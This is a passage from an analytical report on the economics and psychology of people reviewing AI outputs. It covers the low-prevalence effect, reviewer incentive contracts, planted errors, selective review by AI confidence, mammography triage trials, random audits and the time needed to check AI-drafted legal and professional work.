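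When 20% of the feedback images showed cancer, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% of the feedback images showed cancer, users missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, so the two error rates were much closer together. The images they had to label contained the same share of cancerous cells in both cases.

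Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells at a prevalence of 10%. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because most students were usually wrong about the same kind of image. A firm that adds reviewers and follows the majority may gain little if the reviewers have all learned to expect no errors.

### Whether the effect extends to AI-written text

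No published experiment appears to have tested this on professionals reviewing AI-written text. The evidence above comes from visual tasks. A similar effect is reasonable to expect in text, but its size could be very different.

This effect may depend largely on feedback. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people's criterion shifted more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Without feedback, the shift sometimes disappears. In experiments by Lyu and others, which Caruso and colleagues cite, both novices and experts became reluctant to report rare cancerous cells only when they received feedback. In some categorization tasks without feedback, rarity made people more willing to report a target.

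A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes seldom hears about the errors they missed, so this effect could be weaker for them than for the people in those experiments. A lawyer looking up citations gets constant feedback, because every real case they find confirms that the AI was right. How much evidence they need before flagging an error hardly matters for an invented case, since a database search shows whether the case exists. But after 500 successful searches they may stop searching, and then they will miss even the invented cases that a search would have easily exposed. Visual search researchers similarly distinguish the evidence people need to identify a target from the point at which they stop looking.

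### Why effort becomes expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study reviewers who could catch errors but may not make the effort. A firm can't easily see how hard a reviewer concentrates, so it pays for results. When the AI rarely makes mistakes, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets almost the same results as one who reads carefully. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that a firm may rationally delay adopting better AI, use it without review, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

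*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models a related problem in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to deter shirking.

Yin and colleagues prove how quickly the cost of motivating careful review grows as errors become rarer. Suppose careful reading takes $3 worth of effort per output and catches 60% of errors, while approving outputs unread takes no effort and catches none. The firm pays the reviewer a reward for each output that turns out correct. If the AI errs 10% of the time, careful reading makes another 6% of outputs correct, so it earns the reviewer an extra 6% of the reward on average. The reward must therefore be at least $50 to justify the $3 of effort. If the AI errs 1% of the time, careful reading earns only an extra 0.6%, so the reward must be at least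 $500, and at a 0.1% error rate it must be at least $5,000.

The firm pays this reward for nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct whether or not anyone read it. Its average cost per output therefore grows roughly as 1/*p*, the slowest growth possible when pay is linear in the number of correct outputs.

Fining reviewers for errors doesn't help in this model, because pay can never fall below zero. If a correct output must earn $500 more than a wrong one, it must earn at least $500, even when the wrong one earns nothing. The result applies less well to lawyers and doctors than to people paid per image, because court sanctions or the loss of a licence can take far more from them than their fee. But the penalty they fear would still have to grow as errors become rarer, and many errors are never discovered.

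Yin and colleagues then consider any pay rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, including bonuses for high scores and random spot checks. The argument has three steps:

1. Raising the catch rate by one point raises final accuracy by only *p* points. To reward the effort, the reviewer's benefit from pay must therefore rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by *p*.
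2. The share of outputs still wrong after review is *p*(1 − *d*), which shrinks in proportion to *p* at a given level of effort. So the closer accuracy gets to 100%, the more steeply the benefit must rise.
3. Adding up these ever steeper rises gives a total that grows at least as fast as log(1/*p*). Each tenfold drop in the error rate adds at least a fixed amount to the benefit the firm must provide, without limit.

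The proof assumes that one pay rule, covering a fixed number of outputs, must work at every error rate. A firm can do much better by lengthening the batch as the AI improves. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay about $9,900 for each error-free batch of 1,000 outputs. Careful reading raises the chance of a clean batch from 37% to 67%, which is just enough to compensate the reviewer for $3,000 of effort, and the average cost is under $7 per output instead of $5,000. But someone would have to check all 1,000 outputs again to know whether the reviewer had earned the bonus.

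### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose solving this by planting errors with known answers and paying reviewers for correcting them. Suppose the firm plants errors in 2% of the outputs, and a careful reviewer corrects 60% of these, or 1.2% of everything they read. A bonus of $250 per correction then earns the reviewer an average of $3 per output, enough to make the effort worthwhile. This cost doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so it is the same whether the AI errs on one output in 100 or one in 100,000. The firm must also pay for producing the planted errors and for the time reviewers spend on them.

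The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors at a glance, because they can then collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected. Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity but may look unnatural, which matters less if reviewers have to read the output carefully to notice them. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers, so their results don't show how real ones would respond.

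Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on people in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They start from a calculation a rational person might make. If a correct answer pays six pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and thinking takes a penny's worth of effort, that person should accept the AI's answer unless their own is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time.

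In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. The others earned three pence, plus a bonus if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A three-pence bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of good decisions. A six-pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence made people less likely to accept its mistakes and improved their results. The second scheme depends on the AI's confidence being informative, and as described earlier, it often isn't.

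### The break-even with a falling catch rate

The contract example assumed that a lawyer always catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct clauses. The table compares that assumption with two ways the catch rate could fall as the AI improves.

In the third column, the lawyer demands more evidence before overriding the AI as errors become rarer. The catch rate falls by 12 percentage points for each tenfold drop in the error rate, which is between the 11 points implied by the mammography study and the 14 implied by Wolfe's experiment. The lawyer's ability to tell errors from correct answers stays the same, so the wrong-override rate falls too, to 1.4% when the AI errs 1% of the time.

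In the last column, the lawyer makes less effort. Under the simple cost of effort that Yin and colleagues use as an illustration, a reviewer paid a fixed amount per correct output would choose a catch rate proportional to *p*. The table assumes that the wrong-override rate falls in the same proportion and that the firm still pays $100 per check.

| AI error rate | Value per clause, catch rate fixed at 60% | If the lawyer demands more evidence | If the lawyer makes less effort |
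|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$487 | +$487 (catches 60%) | +$487 (catches 60%) |
| 5% | +$186 | +$170 (56%) | +$43 (30%) |
| 2% | +$5 | −$6 (52%) | −$79 (12%) |
| 1% | −$55 | −$59 (48%) | −$95 (6%) |
| Break-even error rate | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

With a fixed catch rate, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% reduces the value of review by $301 per clause. The reduction is $316 if the lawyer demands more evidence and $444 if they make less effort, because they then catch only a quarter as many errors. The value then drops faster at first and levels off near −$100 instead of falling in a straight line. At that level, the lawyer catches almost nothing and the firm loses little more than the fee.

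On these assumptions, the loss of effort matters far more than the change in criterion. At an error rate of 0.1%, the lawyer who demands more evidence spoils fewer correct clauses, and so costs the firm slightly less than one with fixed rates ($100 against $109). The low-prevalence effect would matter more if catch rates in text fell as steeply as they did in the airport game.

### What has helped

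Planted errors can also counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors seem more common. Many countries already require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding known targets raised the share of other targets students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

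Planting targets made students better at finding only the kind that was planted. When every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that students inspected about as many letters as before but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain the result. A law firm that plants only invented cases may therefore not help its lawyers spot misrepresented holdings.

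Becker and colleagues also planted many targets, raising the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40% in that experiment. A few planted errors with large bonuses can keep a reviewer motivated, but they may not change how common errors seem. Suppose the AI in the contract example errs 0.5% of the time and the firm plants enough errors to make the rate look like 5%. If the lawyer then catches errors as they would at a true rate of 5%, the catch rate rises by 12 percentage points, which is worth $6 per clause. Reading the planted clauses costs almost $5 per real clause, and someone also has to write them. Planting errors is much easier to justify where a missed error costs $100,000.

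Other results on planted targets are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

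When targets are rare, telling people the result of every search mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on a set rich in targets makes people readier to report one. Some researchers have produced the same effect by falsely telling people that they missed targets. But in a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses made people report too many cancers. Using this method in a hospital would also require deceiving doctors.

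A more honest option is to ask reviewers how likely an output is to be wrong, and let the firm decide how high that likelihood must be before it treats the output as an error. Epping and colleagues had some users give a likelihood instead of a yes or no, then used images with known answers to correct for the users' tendency to underestimate the likelihood of cancer. In the group that saw few cancers in its feedback, combining nine people's yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine people's corrected likelihoods missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. A firm would need enough outputs with known answers to make the same correction.

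*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for finding rare targets helped people detect them, but that prevalence influenced people more than reward did.

Reviewing AI drafts in smaller batches might help if reviewers miss errors because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. More evidence of skill or a bigger bonus might not prevent that. None of the experiments described here tested whether smaller batches raise the catch rate. The nearest evidence is a study of patent examiners, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. That supports giving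 reviewers enough time, but a reviewer with plenty of time can still lose concentration after a hundred correct drafts.

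## How much to check, and which outputs

The contract example simplifies review by treating every check as a thorough reading that costs $100. In practice, a reviewer can skim a draft or spend an hour on it, and a firm can review only some drafts. Review that loses money when every output is checked in full may still be profitable if the checks are shorter or cover fewer outputs.

### How long to look

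*Counting the Bandages* treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the time a reviewer needs to find it is random, with a mean of *s* minutes. The catch rate after *t* minutes of checking is then

*d* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*s*)

If a given error takes a reviewer 5 minutes to find on average, the reviewer catches 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. This curve comes from search theory developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where the target is, so in each further minute the reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors.

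The review cost *c* is now simply the checking time *t*. If losses are also in minutes, and the reviewer never overrides a correct output, the net value of a review is

*V* = *p·L*·(1 − e^(−*t*/*s*)) − *t*

Each extra minute of checking saves (*p·L*/*s*)·e^(−*t*/*s*) minutes on average. This saving shrinks as the search goes on, and the reviewer should stop when it has fallen to one minute, which happens at

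*t* = *s*·ln(*p·L*/*s*)

If *p* is below *s*/*L*, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, so the reviewer shouldn't check at all. In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it leads to a loss of 600. *L* is therefore 590 minutes, and the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts still wrong afterwards | Net value per draft |
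|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% | 41.7 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% | 15.6 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% | 0.1 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | – | 0.5% | 0 |

In the model, until the AI is good enough to use unchecked, improving it shortens review but doesn't reduce the number of wrong drafts the client receives (fourth column). The reviewer searches until only 0.85% of drafts still contain an error, because searching beyond that point costs more than it saves. If the AI makes fewer errors to begin with, the reviewer reaches that point sooner. Each halving of the AI's error rate saves about 3.5 minutes of checking per draft.

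The firm has to make checking quicker to lower the share of wrong drafts. If links to the source documents halved the mean search time, that share would also halve, to 0.42%.

The catch rate in the table falls from 92% to 15%, although the reviewer is equally skilled and conscientious throughout. A falling catch rate can therefore reflect either inattention or a sensible response to a better AI. A reviewer who kept spending 12.3 minutes per draft after the error rate fell to 1% would lose about 7 minutes on each.

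### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Reviewers decide how long to check based on the error rate they expect, which may be wrong. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of drafts but the reviewer thinks it errs on 1%. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with errors instead of 0.85%. This saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the extra errors lose an average of 45, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

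A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten expects an error in every draft and checks each for 23.9 minutes. That is 11.5 minutes too long, but the extra checking prevents some errors, so the net loss is only 7 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* concludes that overestimating an AI's error rate is better than underestimating it.

This advice holds only when the AI errs often enough. If the AI errs on 2% of drafts, a reviewer who thinks it errs on 0.2% won't check, and loses the 2.5 minutes that the best review would have gained. A reviewer who thinks it errs on 20% loses 7 minutes. In this example, underestimating the error rate tenfold loses less time than overestimating it tenfold once the true rate is below about 3%. With stakes ten times as high, that threshold drops to about 0.3%, so overestimating remains the better mistake until the AI is much more reliable.

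There is some evidence that people with AI work faster and make more mistakes, as over-trust would predict. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. But mistakes in an experiment had little consequence for the participants, so they may have known the risk and decided that careful checking wasn't worth it. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that the data can't distinguish these explanations, and its own test of the prediction used AI reviewers rather than people.

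### What depends on the search curve

A reviewer who trusts the AI more never checks for longer and never lets fewer errors through, however the catch rate rises with time. The exact numbers, including the constant 0.85%, depend on the curve of catch rate against time. In simulations with two other curves, the share of drafts still wrong after review changed as the AI improved. It also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error they find. In that case, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the AI errs on 30% of them, and slightly more, 0.84%, when it errs on only 2%.

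The difference is larger when the reviewer can finish the search. An analyst who needs 3 minutes to look up each of nine figures can check a whole brief in 27 minutes and miss nothing. If any of the figures could be the wrong one, each lookup is worth as much as the last, so the analyst should check either all nine or none. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI errs on more than 27/590 of briefs, or about 4.6%. If the AI errs on 5% of briefs, the analyst checks every figure and no errors reach clients. With a better AI that errs on 4%, the analyst checks nothing, so clients receive all of its errors, though the firm is still slightly better off overall.

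The model also assumes that repairs always work and that reviewers never spoil correct passages. If reviewers sometimes do, the best checking time is probably shorter, because a longer search gives them more chances to spoil something.

### Choosing which outputs to review

So far we have assumed that every draft is equally likely to be wrong. If a firm can tell which drafts are riskier, it can focus its reviewers' time on those. An earlier example did this by separating routine clauses from unusual ones. Selective review does the same with any signal that predicts errors, such as the AI's own confidence.

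Suppose an AI gets 1% of contract clauses wrong, which is below the break-even rate of 1.9%. But its error rate is 8% on the tenth of clauses it is least confident about and about 0.2% on the rest, so eight of the ten errors in 1,000 clauses are in that tenth. The table assumes the reviewer is the lawyer from the contract example, who catches 60% of errors.

| What the lawyer reviews | Clauses read | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Net value |
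|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 0.6 | 9.4 | −$5,500 |
| The least confident tenth | 100 | 4.8 | 5.2 | +$36,600 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 6 | 4 | −$54,900 |

Reviewing every clause would catch 1.2 more errors than reviewing only the least confident tenth, at a cost of about $86,000 per additional error. A less accurate confidence ranking would still be useful. Review pays if the selected clauses have an error rate above 1.9%, which requires the least confident tenth to contain about a fifth of the errors.

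The firm should also consider how much an error would cost. Reviewing a clause with a 0.5% chance of a $100,000 error gains the firm about $185 on average, while reviewing one with a 3% chance of a $5,000 error loses it about $25. If the firm ranked clauses only by confidence, it would review the second clause before the first.

This also changes which AI a firm should buy. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide when people take over the cases an AI is unsure about. Suppose one AI errs on 1% of clauses and its confidence doesn't help identify which ones. Reviewing its work would cost more than it saves, so the firm accepts ten errors per 1,000 clauses, which cost $100,000. Another AI errs on 1.5%, but 12 of its 15 errors are in the tenth of clauses it is least confident about. If the firm reviews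 that tenth, its total cost is about $89,000, so the less accurate AI is the better purchase.

The important property here is *calibration*, meaning that when an AI is 90% confident, it is right nine times out of ten. Sayin and colleagues found that complex models with poor calibration can be worth less than simple, decades-old ones that are easier to calibrate. They also note that some AI services don't report a confidence level.

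### Triage in breast screening

The strongest evidence for directing people's attention this way comes from breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or a procedure in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the mammogram themselves.

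*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in that group than in the other, and found 338 cancers compared with 262. They called back about the same share of healthy women in both groups.

Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because screening also finds some that would never have caused harm. The number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years, shows more directly what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

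The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure may have let through anywhere from a third fewer cancers to almost a fifth more. The result met the trial's target of ruling out a 20% increase. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

The trial can't show how much of this came from triage, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's marks to help them. They were shown the risk scores too, because Hernström and colleagues hoped this would help them miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Selective review may therefore counter the low-prevalence effect, since reviewers who know they are reading the riskiest outputs have reason to expect errors.

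In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every woman's scan. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography* describes a Spanish trial in which an AI scored the scans of 31,301 women. Under the strategy being tested, the AI declared the 19,917 with the lowest scores normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. For comparison, two radiologists without AI also read every scan.

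The AI procedure needed 64% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard one. But it called back 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, an increase above the trial's acceptable limit. The standard readers found 11 cancers among the scans the AI had classified as normal, or about one in 1,800, compared with one in 47 among the other scans, so the AI's ranking was very informative.

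Whether it was right to leave the low-risk scans unread depends on how long they take to read. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a Norwegian study, puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds. Finding those 11 cancers took almost 40,000 readings, or roughly 30 to 60 hours of radiologists' time per cancer. Many people would think that time well spent, although a full comparison would also count the false alarms from the same readings. If radiologists had used AI for the high-risk scans and read the others as before, they would have found 239 cancers.

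Because each reading is quick, the time savings are also smaller than the percentages suggest. In MASAI, they total 400 to 800 hours across four screening sites over 20 months, before subtracting the cost of the AI. The Norwegian study concluded that even replacing one of the two readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend most of their time on other tasks. For screening programmes with enough radiologists, the extra cancers found may matter more than the hours saved.

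### Systems that learn when to defer

In both trials, the number of people who read a scan depended on a fixed score. In *learned deferral*, a second model learns from past cases when the AI tends to be right and when a clinician tends to be right, and sends each new case to one or the other. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one such system, CoDoC, which uses the confidence of an AI that reads medical images. In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, it needed fewer human readings and raised fewer false alarms than clinicians alone. The survey also describes a language model that passes uncertain cases to a clinician, along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis.

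Researchers have often used simulated clinicians to test systems that decide when an AI should defer to a clinician. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9% and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

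Sun and colleagues then added a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's output. The best version of this system was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. It achieved these results even when its only information about a case was the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple list of conditions for which the AI needs help, without any measure of confidence.

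This result needs to be replicated, because 324 images is a small sample and 97.5% was the best result among many versions of the system. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' answers, so the system never learned any individual's strengths. They found similar gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but in those they simulated the AI's help.

### Confident errors

Selective review cannot catch errors in outputs that nobody selects. In the contract example, two of the ten errors are in clauses the AI was confident about, so the lawyer never reviews them. If a new version of the AI cuts the errors in the low-confidence tenth from eight to three but leaves those two, the total falls from ten to five, but the share the lawyer cannot catch rises from 20% to 40%.

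As described earlier, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In breast cancer screening, the AI has improved mainly on cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of the AI used in both trials. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%.

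Not all the low scores for interval cancers were mistakes, since some of these cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible on the scan. But when a cancer was visible, a low score would have drawn attention away from a patient whose cancer radiologists were already likely to miss.

Confident errors can also cluster in one kind of case. In the Spanish trial, nine of the 11 cancers that the AI scored as low risk were in *tomosynthesis* scans, which build a three-dimensional image of the breast and made up only 45% of all scans. In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular ones (31 compared with 40). That difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study didn't find lower AI scores for this type.

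A confidence level is most likely to mislead when the work changes. Sayin and colleagues found that measures of a model's performance became less reliable on data unlike its training data. If a law firm set its confidence cut-off using supply contracts and then has the AI draft licences, the AI's confidence levels may stay the same while its errors become more frequent.

### What random audits add

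A firm that reviews only low-confidence outputs won't notice such a change. Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they detect, which are only a share *d* of all errors. Under selective review, the detected errors also come only from the outputs selected for review. If the error rate among the 900 confident clauses rose from 0.2% to 5%, the errors escaping from that group would rise from 2 to 45, but the lawyer would still catch about five errors in the other group and conclude that nothing had changed.

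The remedy is to check a small random sample of the outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed. Each audit costs the firm about $100 on average, so auditing 20 of the 900 clauses uses up about $2,000 of the $36,600 gained from selective review. If the error rate has risen to 5% and the auditor catches 60% of errors, 100 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 audits per batch of 1,000 clauses, that takes five batches, and more than 200 errors may go out in that time. It would be safer to audit 100 clauses from the first batch after any change to the AI or the type of work, and fewer later.

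A single error in the sample doesn't prove that the error rate has risen. Even at the old rate of 0.2%, 100 audits would find an error about 12% of the time. It makes sense to audit more clauses before deciding whether to review them all. The firm needs the larger number of clean audits calculated earlier to justify leaving the group unreviewed in the first place.

Random audits are much better at detecting a large change than a rare type of error. If the Spanish programme had left the low-risk scans unread and audited a random 5% of them, it would have read about 1,000 scans and had a 43% chance of including any of the 11 cancers. It would almost certainly not have learned that most of the cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. A programme that suspects such a weakness can sample that type of scan more heavily, then weight the results to keep its estimate of the overall error rate correct.

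Auditors are especially prone to the low-prevalence effect because nearly everything they read is correct. They should therefore work more slowly than ordinary reviewers, without seeing the AI's confidence. For judgements such as a diagnosis, they should also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. These precautions would be too expensive for every output, but a firm that audits one in 50 can afford them.

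## Whether checking AI-drafted legal and financial work costs less than producing it

So far, this report has compared reviewing a draft with using it unreviewed. A lawyer who signs a court filing can't skip the review if the court's rules require one. The firm must then either check an AI's draft or do the work without AI, so it needs to know which takes less time.

### The checking ratio

The *checking ratio* is the time it takes to check a draft divided by the time it takes to produce the same work unaided. If a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a clause and 15 minutes to check one, the ratio is 25%. A firm that checks every clause can save at most 75% of the lawyer's time. A more accurate AI doesn't raise this limit, because the lawyer has to read the correct drafts too.

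The most useful data on this ratio come from GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including law and accounting. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. The checking ratio is therefore 27%, which limits experts who check AI drafts to about 3.7 times their unaided speed. Including the 4.5 minutes or so that GPT-5 took to write each draft lowers the limit to just under 3.6.

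The actual gain is smaller because some drafts aren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert reviews one draft and, if it is unsatisfactory, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)·*H*

where *M* is the AI's drafting time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the task takes by hand and *w* the share of drafts that are good enough. (This *M* is not the loss per wrong override.) Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39.

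Having the AI try a task once before an expert does it saves time only if the share of acceptable drafts is higher than the ratio of checking time to the time the expert would need to do the work, plus a small allowance for the AI's own time. Only 12.5% of GPT-4o's drafts were acceptable, so trying it first would have made the experts slower.

More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5's work won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons. I calculated the last three rows of the table using GPT-5's drafting time.

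| Share of drafts accepted | Review time | Expected time per task | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 109 minutes | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 109 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5, counting ties) | 109 minutes | 175 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 84.9%, with quicker review | 54.5 minutes | 120 minutes | 3.4 times |

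Part of the rise from 39% to 84.9% comes from counting ties, which the older figure leaves out. Even so, the table shows that for an AI as good as GPT-5.5, halving review time would help almost as much as eliminating every failed draft.

These estimates depend on two debatable assumptions. The first is that review takes 109 minutes, which is how long graders took to compare and rank pieces of work, one of them by a human. A professional reviewing a single draft would have less to read, but might check it more carefully before signing it. The second is that a rejected draft is worthless, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker than the human version. If every rejected draft took no time to fix, GPT-5's speedup would reach the limit of 3.6. *Counting the Bandages* therefore concludes only that the speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.6.

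Recorded working times suggest a value near the bottom of that range. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), experts who used AI on GDPval tasks took about 23% less time than experts without it, making them about 1.3 times as fast. The times include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The assisted work also seems to have been better, since another AI's output matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as the unaided work. But an AI judged those comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 they both assessed.

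### The price of an escaped error

A professional who works faster with AI may also make more mistakes. The *break-even price* introduced earlier from *Counting the Bandages* is the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that end up wrong. If an error that gets past review wastes more minutes than this, using the AI loses time overall.

The consultants described earlier, who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. For them, the AI was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer within 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Another group, which had GPT-4 without the overview, saved 6.8 minutes and was wrong 13.9 points more often, which gives a limit of about 49 minutes. The two limits are close even though the groups differed a great deal in speed and accuracy. A client who had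 already acted on bad advice would usually need far longer to undo the mistake.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, but their data allow a rough break-even calculation. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most about 1.8% of all its drafts. If reviewers catch 60% of these, about 0.7% of tasks end in a catastrophic error. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task when the expert tries it once, so these errors would outweigh the saving if each did damage worth more than about 100 hours of work. This assumes that experts working alone never make mistakes that bad.

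### The verification-value paradox

The best-known argument that checking cancels the benefit of AI comes from the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI is disconnected from reality and isn't transparent, so a lawyer can't assume that its output is right.
2. Lawyers' most important duties include honesty, integrity and not misleading the court.
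3. Lawyers must therefore verify the output by hand.
4. The net value of AI is what it saves minus what this verification costs.
5. As AI makes lawyers more efficient, the need to verify grows correspondingly.
6. The net value of AI to lawyers is therefore often negligible.

The definition in step 4 is broad. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes a passage in which verification covers completeness and relevance as well as accuracy. For step 5, The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use* reports Yuvaraj's argument that "the more we trust AI, the more costly mistakes are to clients".

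The first three steps are sound for court filings, but in the fifth Yuvaraj confuses the need for a check with the time it takes. If a mistake would cost the client ten times as much, checking for it is worth ten times as much, but searching a database for a case takes no longer. Higher stakes do justify a more thorough search for errors, though not a proportionally longer one. In the search model from the previous section, where an error takes five minutes to find on average, a tenfold increase in the loss adds only about 11.5 minutes to the best checking time. The conclusion therefore holds only for work with a checking ratio close to 100%, and Yuvaraj doesn't show how much legal work that is.

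Law Journal Newsletters (2026) explains the paradox as a difference between tasks, with low verification costs for low-stakes work and high ones for core legal work. This is closer to the truth, but a task's stakes are a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, even though the answer can matter enormously to a client.

A practising lawyer attacks the paradox in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, an article in a Canadian legal magazine, on five grounds:

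- Lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and editing a mediocre draft is faster than writing from nothing.
- Many litigators don't read the cases they cite, so AI has exposed poor checking rather than caused it.
- General chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, and their failures say little about specialised products.
- People make mistakes too.
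- The studies Yuvaraj relies on are out of date.

The point about existing checks is the strongest. GDPval's calculation similarly includes the time spent reviewing the AI's work but leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's. If that review also took 109 minutes, the unaided task would take 513 minutes, and the limit for GPT-5 would rise from 3.6 to 4.5.

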